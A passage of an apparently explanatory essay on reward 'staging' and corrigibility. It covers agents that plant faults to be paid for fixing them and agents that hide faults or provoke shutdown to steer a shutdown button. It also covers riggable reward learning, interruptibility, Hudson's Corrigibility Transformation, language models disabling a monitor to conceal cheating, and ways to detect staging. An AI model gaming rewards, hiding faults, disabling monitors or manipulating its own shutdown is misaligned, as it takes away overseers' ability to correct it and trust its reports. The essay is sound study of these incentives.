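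The model also writes the challenge, which is a second precursor. It earns 0.4 for judging that challenge correctly, which is easy if the challenge is obviously bad. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore leave the challenging turn out of training, and they claim that the model then cannot learn to soften its challenges. This claim is too strong, because the same weights produce all the turns, and training the others can still change how the model argues.

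Tests with fixed challengers provide better evidence. Against arguments written by a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B, the trained model ended on the right answer 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the original model. The trained model did not write these challenges, so it could not have produced the gain by making them softer.

Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with SCoRe, using α = 10. The Gemma version got only 32.9 per cent of its first answers right, against about 37 per cent for the other trained versions, but this low score is not evidence for or against staging. The first-attempt formula predicts staging only if later rewards counted in full towards earlier turns. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which could mean that they did, or that each turn got credit only for its own reward. The scores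 also varied widely between training runs, and half of the training kept first answers close to those of the untrained model, which were worse.

### Coding agents, doubt and confession

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a coding agent that introduces faults so that it can be rewarded for fixing them. This could happen only if the reward counted repairs, for example by giving points for each test that goes from failing to passing, and the agent could break the code before the count began. An agent rewarded only if all the tests pass at the end gains nothing by breaking one first.

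Neither staged doubt nor staged confession seems to have been documented. A model that earned a bonus for questioning its answer and then confirming it would have an incentive to question answers it had no reason to doubt. Confession is a more awkward case because the model must first misbehave. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task honestly, 0 for cheating and a further 2 for admitting that it cheated. Cheating and confessing then earns more than honest work, so training could reinforce cheating if it credits the later reward to the decision to cheat.

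The lack of reports is only weak evidence that none of this happens, because developers often keep their training rewards private and a planted fault can look exactly like an accidental one.

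## Staging events to escape a penalty

An agent can also stage an event to avoid a penalty. Suppose the office robot loses 3 points if a supervisor finds a mess at the noon inspection. The designer wants the robot to avoid the loss by cleaning the floor. The robot could instead slide a rug over the mess so the supervisor doesn't see it. Or it could leave the mess in plain view and stage an evacuation by setting off the fire alarm at 11:55, so that nobody is there to inspect the floor.

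An agent does better by escaping this way when it would lose more by carrying on. For example, suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step, to make it hurry, and gains 10 at the exit. The exit is 30 steps away. Two steps away is a pit, which ends the run with a penalty of 5. Without discounting, the robot gets 10 − 30 = −20 for walking to the exit and −2 − 5 = −7 for jumping into the pit, so it jumps. The exit reward would have to be more than 23 to make walking to the exit the better choice.

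Discounting also gives the agent a reason to stall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, delaying a penalty of 10 by 100 steps reduces its discounted value to about 3.7, and delaying it forever reduces it to zero.

### Pausing and dying in video games

In 2013, Tom Murphy described a program that plays Nintendo games. It finds numbers in the console's memory that went up while a person played, then searches for button presses that raise them further. It was bad at Tetris, a game of stacking falling blocks. The program paused the game just before the next block would have ended it, and left it paused.

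Pausing prevented the loss, as good stacking would have, but the stack was as high as before, and the game would have ended moments after anyone resumed it. The program could find this escape without having been punished before, because it tries out button presses in advance and compares the results.

The other well-known case comes from a 2017 study by Saunders and colleagues on having people block an agent's dangerous actions during training. An agent playing the game Road Runner learned to get itself killed on the first level and so avoided losing on the second, where it did worse.

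The agent may have staged its death for reward as well as to escape the second level, if dying let it replay part of the first level and collect points there again. To separate the two reasons, one could remove the points from the replayed stretch and retrain the agent. If it still died on the first level, avoiding the second would be enough to explain the behavior.

### Why avoidance persists in animals

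In the 1950s, the psychologist Murray Sidman put rats in a chamber where they received a brief shock every few seconds. Pressing a lever postponed the next shock, and no light or tone warned that one was due. The rats learned to press steadily and avoided most of the shocks. It wasn't obvious what reinforced this habit, because nothing happened after a successful press.

*Two-factor theory*, mainly associated with O. H. Mowrer, explains avoidance in two stages. The animal first learns to fear whatever comes before the shock, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. It then learns to do whatever ends the feared signal, because the relief is rewarding. Sidman's rats had no signal to end, so defenders of the theory proposed that the time since the last press served as one.

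Critics pointed out that well-practised animals often keep avoiding shocks even when they show little fear. In 1966, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline gave rats shocks at random times. Pressing a lever made the shocks less frequent but didn't postpone any particular one, and the rats still learned to press. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that reducing the rate of shocks is reinforcing in itself, even when there is no fear to relieve.

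Temporal-difference learning can reinforce avoidance. Suppose an agent's current state has a value of −4 because a penalty usually follows, and an action with no immediate reward takes it to a state with a value of −1. Without discounting, the prediction error is 0 + (−1) − (−4) = 3. The error is positive, so the action gains value even though the agent received no reward.

Once avoidance works, the agent also stops collecting the evidence that could correct its estimates. Suppose Q-learning has given pressing a value of −0.1, for the effort, and not pressing a value of −5. If someone then disconnects the shocks, an agent that always takes the higher-valued action keeps pressing, so the −5 never changes. Richard Solomon and colleagues saw similar behavior in dogs in 1953. Dogs that had learned to jump a barrier to avoid a shock kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters had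 turned the shock off.

A habit that earns a reward is easier to lose than one that avoids a penalty. If cleaning stops earning anything, the office robot can learn this the next time it mops, while the avoiding agent can learn that the penalty has stopped only when it happens not to press. With a learning rate of 0.5, and counting only the immediate payment, six harmless omissions would raise the estimated value of not pressing from −5 to above −0.1. If the agent chooses between the two actions at random on one step in ten, six omissions take about 120 steps.

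In the reward-removal test, switching off the penalty for an agent that has already learned to avoid it may not change the agent's behaviour for a long time, even if the penalty was the only reason for that behaviour. The tester has to train a new agent without the penalty or block the old agent's avoidance behaviour.

### The shutdown button

A shutdown can be a penalty or a reward, depending on whether the agent values it less or more than carrying on. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent with a button that tells it to shut down. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They use the button as a toy model of the larger problem of getting agents to cooperate in this way, and don't propose it as a real safety device.

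In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's ordinary utility function applies. If they do, a second function applies, which gives the agent a fixed amount s for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent therefore shuts down if they press the button, whatever the value of s, but s affects its first action.

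Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on, and the programmers press the button half the time. By hiding its faults, it can cut the chance of a press to 0.1. By alarming the programmers, it can raise the chance to 0.9. Either manoeuvre costs it 1 if nobody presses. The expected values are then:

| Value of shutdown, s | Act normally | Hide faults | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
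| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent gains by hiding faults when s is below 7.75 and by alarming the programmers when s is above 10.25. Between those values, it does best to leave the button alone. This safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from about 9.78 to 10.03.

Alarming the programmers is staging in the strict sense. The precursor is a reason to press the button, the press is the trigger event and s is the reward. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that someone else presses it. The button, a safety device, would then give the agent a reason for the behaviour it was meant to stop.

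They are also sceptical of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, and would rather remove the agent's incentive to influence the programmers. An agent that still gains by influencing them has a reason to look for a method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

### Utility indifference

An obvious remedy is to set s to 10, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. But a fixed number won't stay right. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 50 from carrying on, a shutdown worth 10 becomes a penalty again. *Utility indifference*, a method due to Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the compensation for each action the agent might take:

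f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the agent's ordinary utility function and U_S is its utility function for shutdown. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives compensation f(a) on top of U_S. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the compensation is 7, and the agent expects 10 either way. If the agent hides its faults and this lowers the value of carrying on to 9, the compensation falls to 6 and the agent expects 9 either way. It therefore has no reason to give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press.

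*Utility indifference*, an explainer on the alignment website Arbital, gives the method three aims. The agent should want to keep the switch working, should not want to prevent a press and should not want to cause one. Soares and colleagues show that their version can fail at all three.

Their first objection is that the agent has too little reason to make the things it builds respond to the button. Suppose an agent running a construction project writes software for its heavy machinery, and could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. Machines that ignore the button are worth 10 if nobody presses it and −100 if somebody does, while machines that obey it are worth 9.99 and 0. The compensation for a press is therefore 110 with machines that ignore the button and 9.99 with machines that obey it. With compensation included, the agent expects 10 from the first kind and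 9.99 from the second, so it builds the dangerous machines for a gain of 0.01.

Their other main objection is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and nobody is going to press the button. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 however the coin lands.

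The arm lets the agent escape a bad result by staging a shutdown. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that people press the button for it. It may also gain by interfering with people who would press the button after good luck. The reason is that the formula makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button, so it treats a plan to have the button pressed after bad news as a way of preventing the bad news.

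Soares and colleagues suggest that *counterfactual* reasoning might solve this. The compensation would then depend on what the agent would have received with the same coin toss and no press. After tails, that amount is 0, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. They leave the details to later work and consider the upkeep problem harder, because full compensation for a shutdown makes the agent careless about how the shutdown goes. A shutdown is also hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

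### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose the arrangement that Soares and colleagues warn against. They would make shutdown an AI's only final goal and put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, which people would remove when it completed useful tasks. If the AI learned to hack, for example, it would use the skill to open the safe containing its shutdown button, and its designers would discover the skill when they found the AI switched off.

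An agent that wants to be shut down has an incentive to misbehave on purpose. Goldstein and Robinson imagine one that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but produces disturbing ones so that people turn it off. They argue that this failure is relatively safe because the agent does get turned off, and that its designers can make the trick less rewarding next time. One option is a "slow shutdown", which first cuts the agent's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation, so that the agent would be fully shut down sooner by doing its job than by misbehaving.

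This works only if the harm the agent does to provoke a shutdown is small enough for the designers to try again. Disturbing pictures probably do little enough harm, but a more powerful agent could give people stronger reasons to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test a development process, and then giving the deployed agents other goals. The deployed agents would then not manipulate people into switching them off, but they would also lack the automatic shutdown that is the proposal's main attraction.

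### Learning from interruptions

Soares and colleagues study an agent that already knows what a shutdown is worth to it. A learning agent must learn this from experience, and its learning rule affects whether it comes to treat interruptions as a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers a supervisor who sometimes presses a red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions and take the agent somewhere safer. An agent that expects reward from the sequence may learn to disable the button. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), Q-learning is already safely interruptible, while a related method called Sarsa needs a modification.

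For example, a delivery robot can take a long corridor, which always earns 8, or a short one that leads to a door. Going through the door earns 10 and turning back earns 0. A supervisor makes the robot turn back on half of its visits. There is no discounting.

Q-learning values the short corridor by the best action available at the door. The supervisor's interventions teach the robot that turning back earns 0, but going through still has a value of 10, so the short corridor is worth 10. Sarsa instead uses the action that the robot actually takes next, a′:

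Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Half of those actions are forced retreats, so the short corridor is worth 5 on average and the robot learns to avoid the supervisor by taking the long one. If it could lock her out for a penalty of 1, the short corridor would earn 9, which is more than the long corridor's 8. Under Q-learning, locking her out would only reduce the short corridor's value from 10 to 9.

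The modification makes Sarsa use the action that the robot would have chosen without the supervisor. Sarsa then values the short corridor at 10 again. The robot still gets sent back half the time and earns 5 on average, less than it would in the long corridor. It takes the short corridor anyway because its learned values ignore the interruptions, much as a utility-indifferent agent acts as if nobody will press its button.

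Q-learning ignores interruptions only in the limit, because its guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. If the supervisor forced it to retreat on every visit, it might never learn what going through the door is worth. The training record also has to show the forced retreat as an action. If it instead showed the robot going through the door and ending up back in the corridor, the value of going through would fall to 5, and the robot would avoid the supervisor under Q-learning too. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the result also requires a description of the world that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals.

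### Events that change the reward

Some agents are still learning their reward function while they act on it. If a person's answer settles which reward function applies, the agent can gain by influencing that answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. A future banker can expect a reward of 10 and a future doctor only 1, because success in banking is easier.

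They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to end up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered its reward by 1 point under both goals. It would then get 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though asking her was the worse choice for either career.

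A process is *unriggable* if every policy leads to the same reward function on average. This holds if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, because the chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks.

A process is *uninfluenceable*, the strictest property, if facts about the world fix the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. If the parents always agree, asking either of them just tells the child what both think. But if they may disagree, the process can't be uninfluenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on whom the child asks.

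An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process counts as unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

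Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each reward function half weight. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

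| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Correct reward for an uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
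| Always the same, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent stages a conversation. It already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only if she gives it, so the agent walks over to get it. In the second row, the agent avoids a conversation because both parents would say "doctor", and hearing this would remove the half-share of the banker's reward that it can still collect. The Tetris program similarly did better by keeping the game from reaching its next event.

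Rigging doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to an incentive to tamper with feedback. But the child asked a real question and received an honest answer, without deceiving anyone or altering any records. It chose whom to ask in order to get the answer it wanted.

The uninfluenceable agent in the table pursues the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, which in this case is going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope within the next hour. That agent can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were instead told to maximise what somebody would have written had it never been switched on.

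The drawback is that the designer has to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct an agent's goals later therefore need another way to stop it from influencing the corrections.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

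Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to provide one. It turns almost any goal into a version that lets people change it through approved channels, which Hudson calls *designated*. In the main example, an agent on a grid must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests.

By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any shutdown request. If the designer penalises refusals, the agent detours to the button, which stops it from receiving requests. If the designer instead rewards it for accepting shutdown, its best policy is to keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes. The penalty and the reward thus give the agent opposite reasons to interfere with the requests, as does setting the value of shutdown too low or too high.

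Hudson first gives the agent the ability to refuse updates at no cost, which makes it pointless to spend anything on preventing them. The agent then gets a new goal, with γ = 0, which gives each action the following reward:

R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a with refusal) + δ if the action accepts updates

Q_G is the long-run return that the agent predicts under its original goal, calculated as if it refused every update. The constant δ is a small bonus for accepting updates. Suppose the detour is worth 9, and the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses updates but 1 if it accepts them, because a shutdown is then likely.

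| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal, with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing updates | **10** | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting updates | 1 | **10.5** |
| Detour to the button, refusing updates | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accepting updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It also has no reason to trigger a request, because it receives δ for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone asks. The agent receives this reward when it selects an action, before the action has consequences, so nothing that happens on the tile can add to the reward.

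Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the precise sense that guaranteeing its survival through every approved update never changes which actions are best. Until somebody requests an update, the agent also performs as well as it would have under the original goal. This performance result assumes that the world reacts to the agent's actions and not to its goal. The construction also requires an original goal that places no value on its own survival.

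The experiments support the claim about accepting updates better than the claim about staging them. In the first experiment, Hudson trained 64 agents of each type on a grid like the one in the example, but with a second tile that sent shutdown signals through an unapproved channel. Each active tile sent a signal 90 per cent of the time. With both tiles active, 89 per cent of the transformed agents accepted an approved shutdown, compared with 9 per cent of agents in a group that received 128 points for accepting one and 32 for reaching the target.

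With those rewards, the second group's best policy was to keep stepping back onto the tile until it triggered a shutdown. Hudson reports that none of the agents learned this and that they went on to the target instead. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because before the main training all the agents had practised reaching the target while refusing shutdown, and most of those in the highly rewarded group never learned to accept a shutdown, let alone seek one.

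In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Hudson writes that agents with a large reward for updates would often ignore a ripe fruit beside them and look for a supervised one. That would be staging, but according to an appendix, the full version, in which agents ignore ripe fruit to get updated as soon as possible, did not appear. Where fruit was scarce, 74 per cent of the agents with a large update reward accepted an update, compared with 95 per cent of the transformed agents, so any attempts to trigger updates weren't very successful.

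Hudson's last experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop their code from running if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With a prompt meant to express the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent. But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may show only that they followed an explicit instruction. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed goal to future work.

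The theory has other gaps. Free refusal discourages an agent from sacrificing anything to prevent updates, but not from preventing them when it loses nothing by doing so. An extension covers new agents that the first agent creates, but it assumes we already know which actions create agents that can't be corrected. Even an agent that accepts shutdown may do serious damage before anyone requests it.

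The transformation also preserves any flaws in the original reward. The robot in the two-state office would let its designer correct the reward, but it would keep tipping over cups, because its immediate rewards would now be the long-run values that favoured spilling.

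## Telling staged events from natural ones

A staged event is a real event, so inspecting the final result doesn't reveal that the agent staged it.

Stricter inspection works well against faked results, but it doesn't reveal staged events. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with a lenient checker and audited their programs with a strict one. They confirmed a hack when a program contained a known exploit, passed the lenient checker and failed the strict one. If a model planted a fault and then repaired it properly, its program would pass both checkers. Evidence of staging has to come from how the fault arose, or from how the number of faults changes when someone alters the reward or the agent's influence.

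### Comparing rates with and without payment

The cheapest and weakest test compares how often the precursor occurs with and without payment. Suppose a company trains two coding agents in the same way, except that one earns a reward for each fault it repairs. Each agent then does 1,000 tasks. The rewarded agent logs a fault in 50 of them and the unrewarded agent in 20. If the reward made no difference, the best estimate of their shared fault rate would be 70 in 2,000, or 3.5 per cent. The usual test statistic, z, divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

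z = (0.050 − 0.020) / √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 3.7

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 comparisons.

This calculation accounts for chance differences in the tasks but not in the training. Two agents can end up with different fault rates even after identical training, so the company should train several agents with the reward and several without. If it trained five of each and the reward had no effect on fault rates, every rewarded agent would have a higher fault rate than every unrewarded one only once in 252 times.

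A reliable gap can still have an innocent explanation. An agent that earns a reward for repairs has a reason to log faults it would otherwise have fixed without reporting them, so the gap may reflect better reporting. The rewarded agent may also have received harder tasks. To separate these explanations from staging, the company can save a copy of the code after every edit and use the same program to search every copy for faults, regardless of what the agents report.

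| Explanation | Faults in the code the agent receives | Faults that appear while it works | Share of faults that it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reporting | same | same | higher |
| Harder tasks | often more | often more | same |
| Staging | same | more | same |

Giving both agents the same tasks rules out the second explanation. This is useful because difficulty can affect both how often an agent exploits a loophole and how often it makes honest mistakes. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Most models cheated more as the games got harder.

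A comparison of rates easily misses staging on a small scale. If the rewarded agent staged only 5 extra faults per 1,000 tasks, giving 25 faults against 20, z would be about 0.75, a difference that could easily be chance. Each agent would have to do about 7,000 tasks before the same difference in rates gave a z of 2. Checking whether a model's first answers get worse, as Abbasloo and Cheng did, has the same weakness. Comparing rates also misses an agent that saves up precursors without adding any. Kelly the dolphin hid litter until a trainer was around, but a count of the litter falling into her pool would have been the same if she hadn't hidden it.

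The table also leaves out haste as an explanation. A rewarded agent may rush from one repair to the next and accidentally cause more faults. The saved copies would then contain extra faults that appeared while the agent worked, just as they would if it had staged them.

### Changing the payment

Rate comparisons are more convincing when the tester changes the reward and observes how the same agent responds. The company can stop rewarding the agent for repairs but keep training it throughout the test, because a policy that no longer learns won't respond to the change. If the agent's faults fall from 50 per 1,000 tasks to 20, and rise again when the reward resumes, any other explanation has to account for both changes and their timing.

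If the company stops rewarding repairs, the agent no longer gains anything from them, but it also receives less reward overall, which could affect its learning in other ways. The company can separate these two effects by replacing the reward for repairs with a fixed reward for every task, regardless of behaviour. If each repair earned 5 points and the agent made 50 repairs in 1,000 tasks, repairs added an average of 0.25 points per task, so the company would add 0.25 points to every task instead. The agent then receives as much reward as before but gains nothing from a fault.

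A *yoked control*, a method from animal psychology, also matches the timing of rewards. The company pairs two learning agents. The first earns rewards for its repairs, and each time it does, the second receives the same reward at the same moment, whatever it is doing. If only the first agent starts making extra faults, neither the amount of reward nor its timing can explain them. One pair isn't enough, because the second agent may sometimes receive a reward just after making a fault, and training could reinforce that fault by coincidence. Skinner thought food had reinforced his pigeons' habits in this way.

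All three versions test whether a behaviour depends on the event being rewarded, but genuine repair work depends on that too. An agent that stops earning rewards for repairs may stop looking for faults, so its log would show fewer of them even if it had never planted any. The tester therefore has to keep counting faults in the saved copies. Even that count can't distinguish planted faults from those caused by haste, because an agent that rushed to reach the next repair would also slow down once repairs earned nothing.

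### Carbon credits for waste gas

Governments accidentally ran something close to this experiment. Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and two schemes under the Kyoto Protocol issued carbon credits for destroying it. The protocol counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne could earn thousands of credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost factories less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. The waste gas was the precursor, its destruction was the trigger event and the credit was the payment. The schemes were meant to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

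The larger scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, covered developing countries and did not credit every period of production. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they produced. The campaign group EIA (2010) had described two plants that produced waste at a higher rate when credits were available than when they weren't. The World Bank, which had invested in such credits, defended the method for calculating them.

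Detecting the problem would not necessarily have stopped the payments. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) calls Schneider's evidence compelling and models the scheme as a two-move game. A developer decides whether to open a plant that is profitable only with credits, and then the scheme's board decides whether to issue them. The board knows that the plant raises emissions, but once the plant is running, refusing credits lets the gas escape, so the board does better to issue them. The developer can foresee this and opens the plant.

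The clearest change in payment rules came in Russia, under the second scheme, Joint Implementation. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two sites that each made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. Two of the projects at first followed rules with safeguards against profiting from extra waste, but in June 2011 they changed how they calculated their credits and dropped the safeguards. At both projects, generation of both waste gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to levels never before seen at those plants, and stayed high. A credit was then worth more than €10, far above the cost of destroying the gas.

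A plant also produces more waste when it sells more of its product, so total waste alone can't show staging. Detecting it also requires measuring the waste per unit of product. Kollmuss and colleagues report that most of the increase came from more waste per unit, which growing demand for coolant would not explain. They put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

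The timing is less informative for the third project, which covered SF₆ at a plant in Perm. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste there rose from 2 per cent of useful output before the plant could earn credits to 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. But the project took shape only in 2011 and 2012 and claimed its credits retroactively, so the increase is evidence of staging only if the plant already expected to earn them.

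A change in reporting accuracy is also harder to rule out than demand as an explanation for the recorded increase. Russia's national inventory put its SF₆ emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Some reports showed a plant burning more HFC-23 than it generated, which is impossible. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that the operators probably made more waste to earn more credits, but the discrepancies leave open how much of the recorded increase was extra gas. An independent meter on the waste pipe would have helped to settle this.

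In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss says the researchers cannot prove fraud and can only point to the facts. The companies did not respond to questions from the journalists whose report Scientific American reprinted.

A later study of the larger scheme, by Munnings, Leard and Bento, compared the excess credits that HFC-23 projects received with the reductions for which they received too little credit. According to Carbon Pulse, the study found that the two may have cancelled out, even though some plants had raised production in the years that set their baselines. This finding concerns the scheme's net effect on emissions, so some plants may still have made waste in order to destroy it.

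Firms are only an analogy for trained agents. A chemical company employs people who can read the crediting rules and work out what an extra tonne of waste is worth, so it is more like an agent that plans than one that learns by trial and error. The case is good evidence that this kind of payment can encourage staging, and it shows which measurements an investigator needs, but we can't infer from it how often a training process would produce the same behaviour.

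### Blocking the agent's influence

Cutting the link between the agent's behaviour and the precursor is a stronger test because the agent is still rewarded when the event occurs naturally. In the coding example, the company can continue training but reward only repairs to faults that were in the code when the agent received it. If the agent had been making faults by accident in its haste to reach the next repair, it would still have a reason to hurry, so the faults should continue. The extra faults should disappear if the agent had been planting them, since it would no longer gain anything by doing so.

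The tester has to keep everything else the same. Gluing down the cups in an office prevents visitors' spills as well as the robot's, so the tester would have to supply messes at the old rate for the robot to clean. The test also misses any way of making messes that the tester has not thought to block, such as using the waste bins.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments of this kind on simple learners. They studied algorithms that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with ample capacity and experience. They built two small "unit tests" to find out which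 learning algorithms reveal such incentives.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. It does best on the current step by predicting zero for each. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. A second prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts the added error to get this later reduction.

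Their second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always earns an agent 0.5 more on the current step but lowers its next reward by 1. They trained the agents with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0), so that only the current reward should count, and an agent passes the test if it mostly defects. Cooperating has the same structure as a deliberate spill, since the agent gives up something now to create the conditions for a larger reward later.

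Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed, although each one still learned with γ = 0. Some learners had high scores because of their earlier actions, so copying the best learners favoured those actions even though the learning rule itself would not have credited them.

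In theory, SCoRe removes the incentive to stage errors by giving a model's first attempt no credit for later rewards. But developers could restore some of that incentive if they trained many versions and kept those that improved most between attempts.

A learner can fail even without selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0 on the second test, and 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced defecting after it had defected, which earned −0.5, and cooperating after it had cooperated, which earned 0. Cooperating therefore seemed about as good as defecting. This happened only when they gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected and started it in the favourable state; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

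Krueger and colleagues used *context swapping* to block the learners' influence, rotating them through separate copies of the environment. A learner could still cooperate, but the benefit went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and none of the Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The largest exception was a population of 10 with replacement after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Cutting the link between a learner's cooperation and its own later reward reduced the behaviour, so that link must have sustained most of it. That doesn't mean the learners represented the later reward, since swapping also breaks up the coincidence that misled Q-learning.

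Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed the users faster. Swapping recommenders between copies of the site had no clear effect on how much the users changed. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies become different over time and a recommender that suits one audience may not suit another. Blocking an agent's influence is informative only if the rest of the task stays the same.

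### Tracing each reward through the record

Experiments on reward and influence describe a policy as a whole. If an agent logs 50 faults where 20 would be normal, about 30 are suspicious, but the totals don't show which ones. With a good enough record, an investigator can trace a single reward back to the event that triggered it, then to the precursor, and then to the action that produced it. A program's edit history, for example, may contain the exact change that introduced a fault. If the agent made that change, the fault may have been staged, but if the fault was already in the code the agent received, the agent was responding to it.

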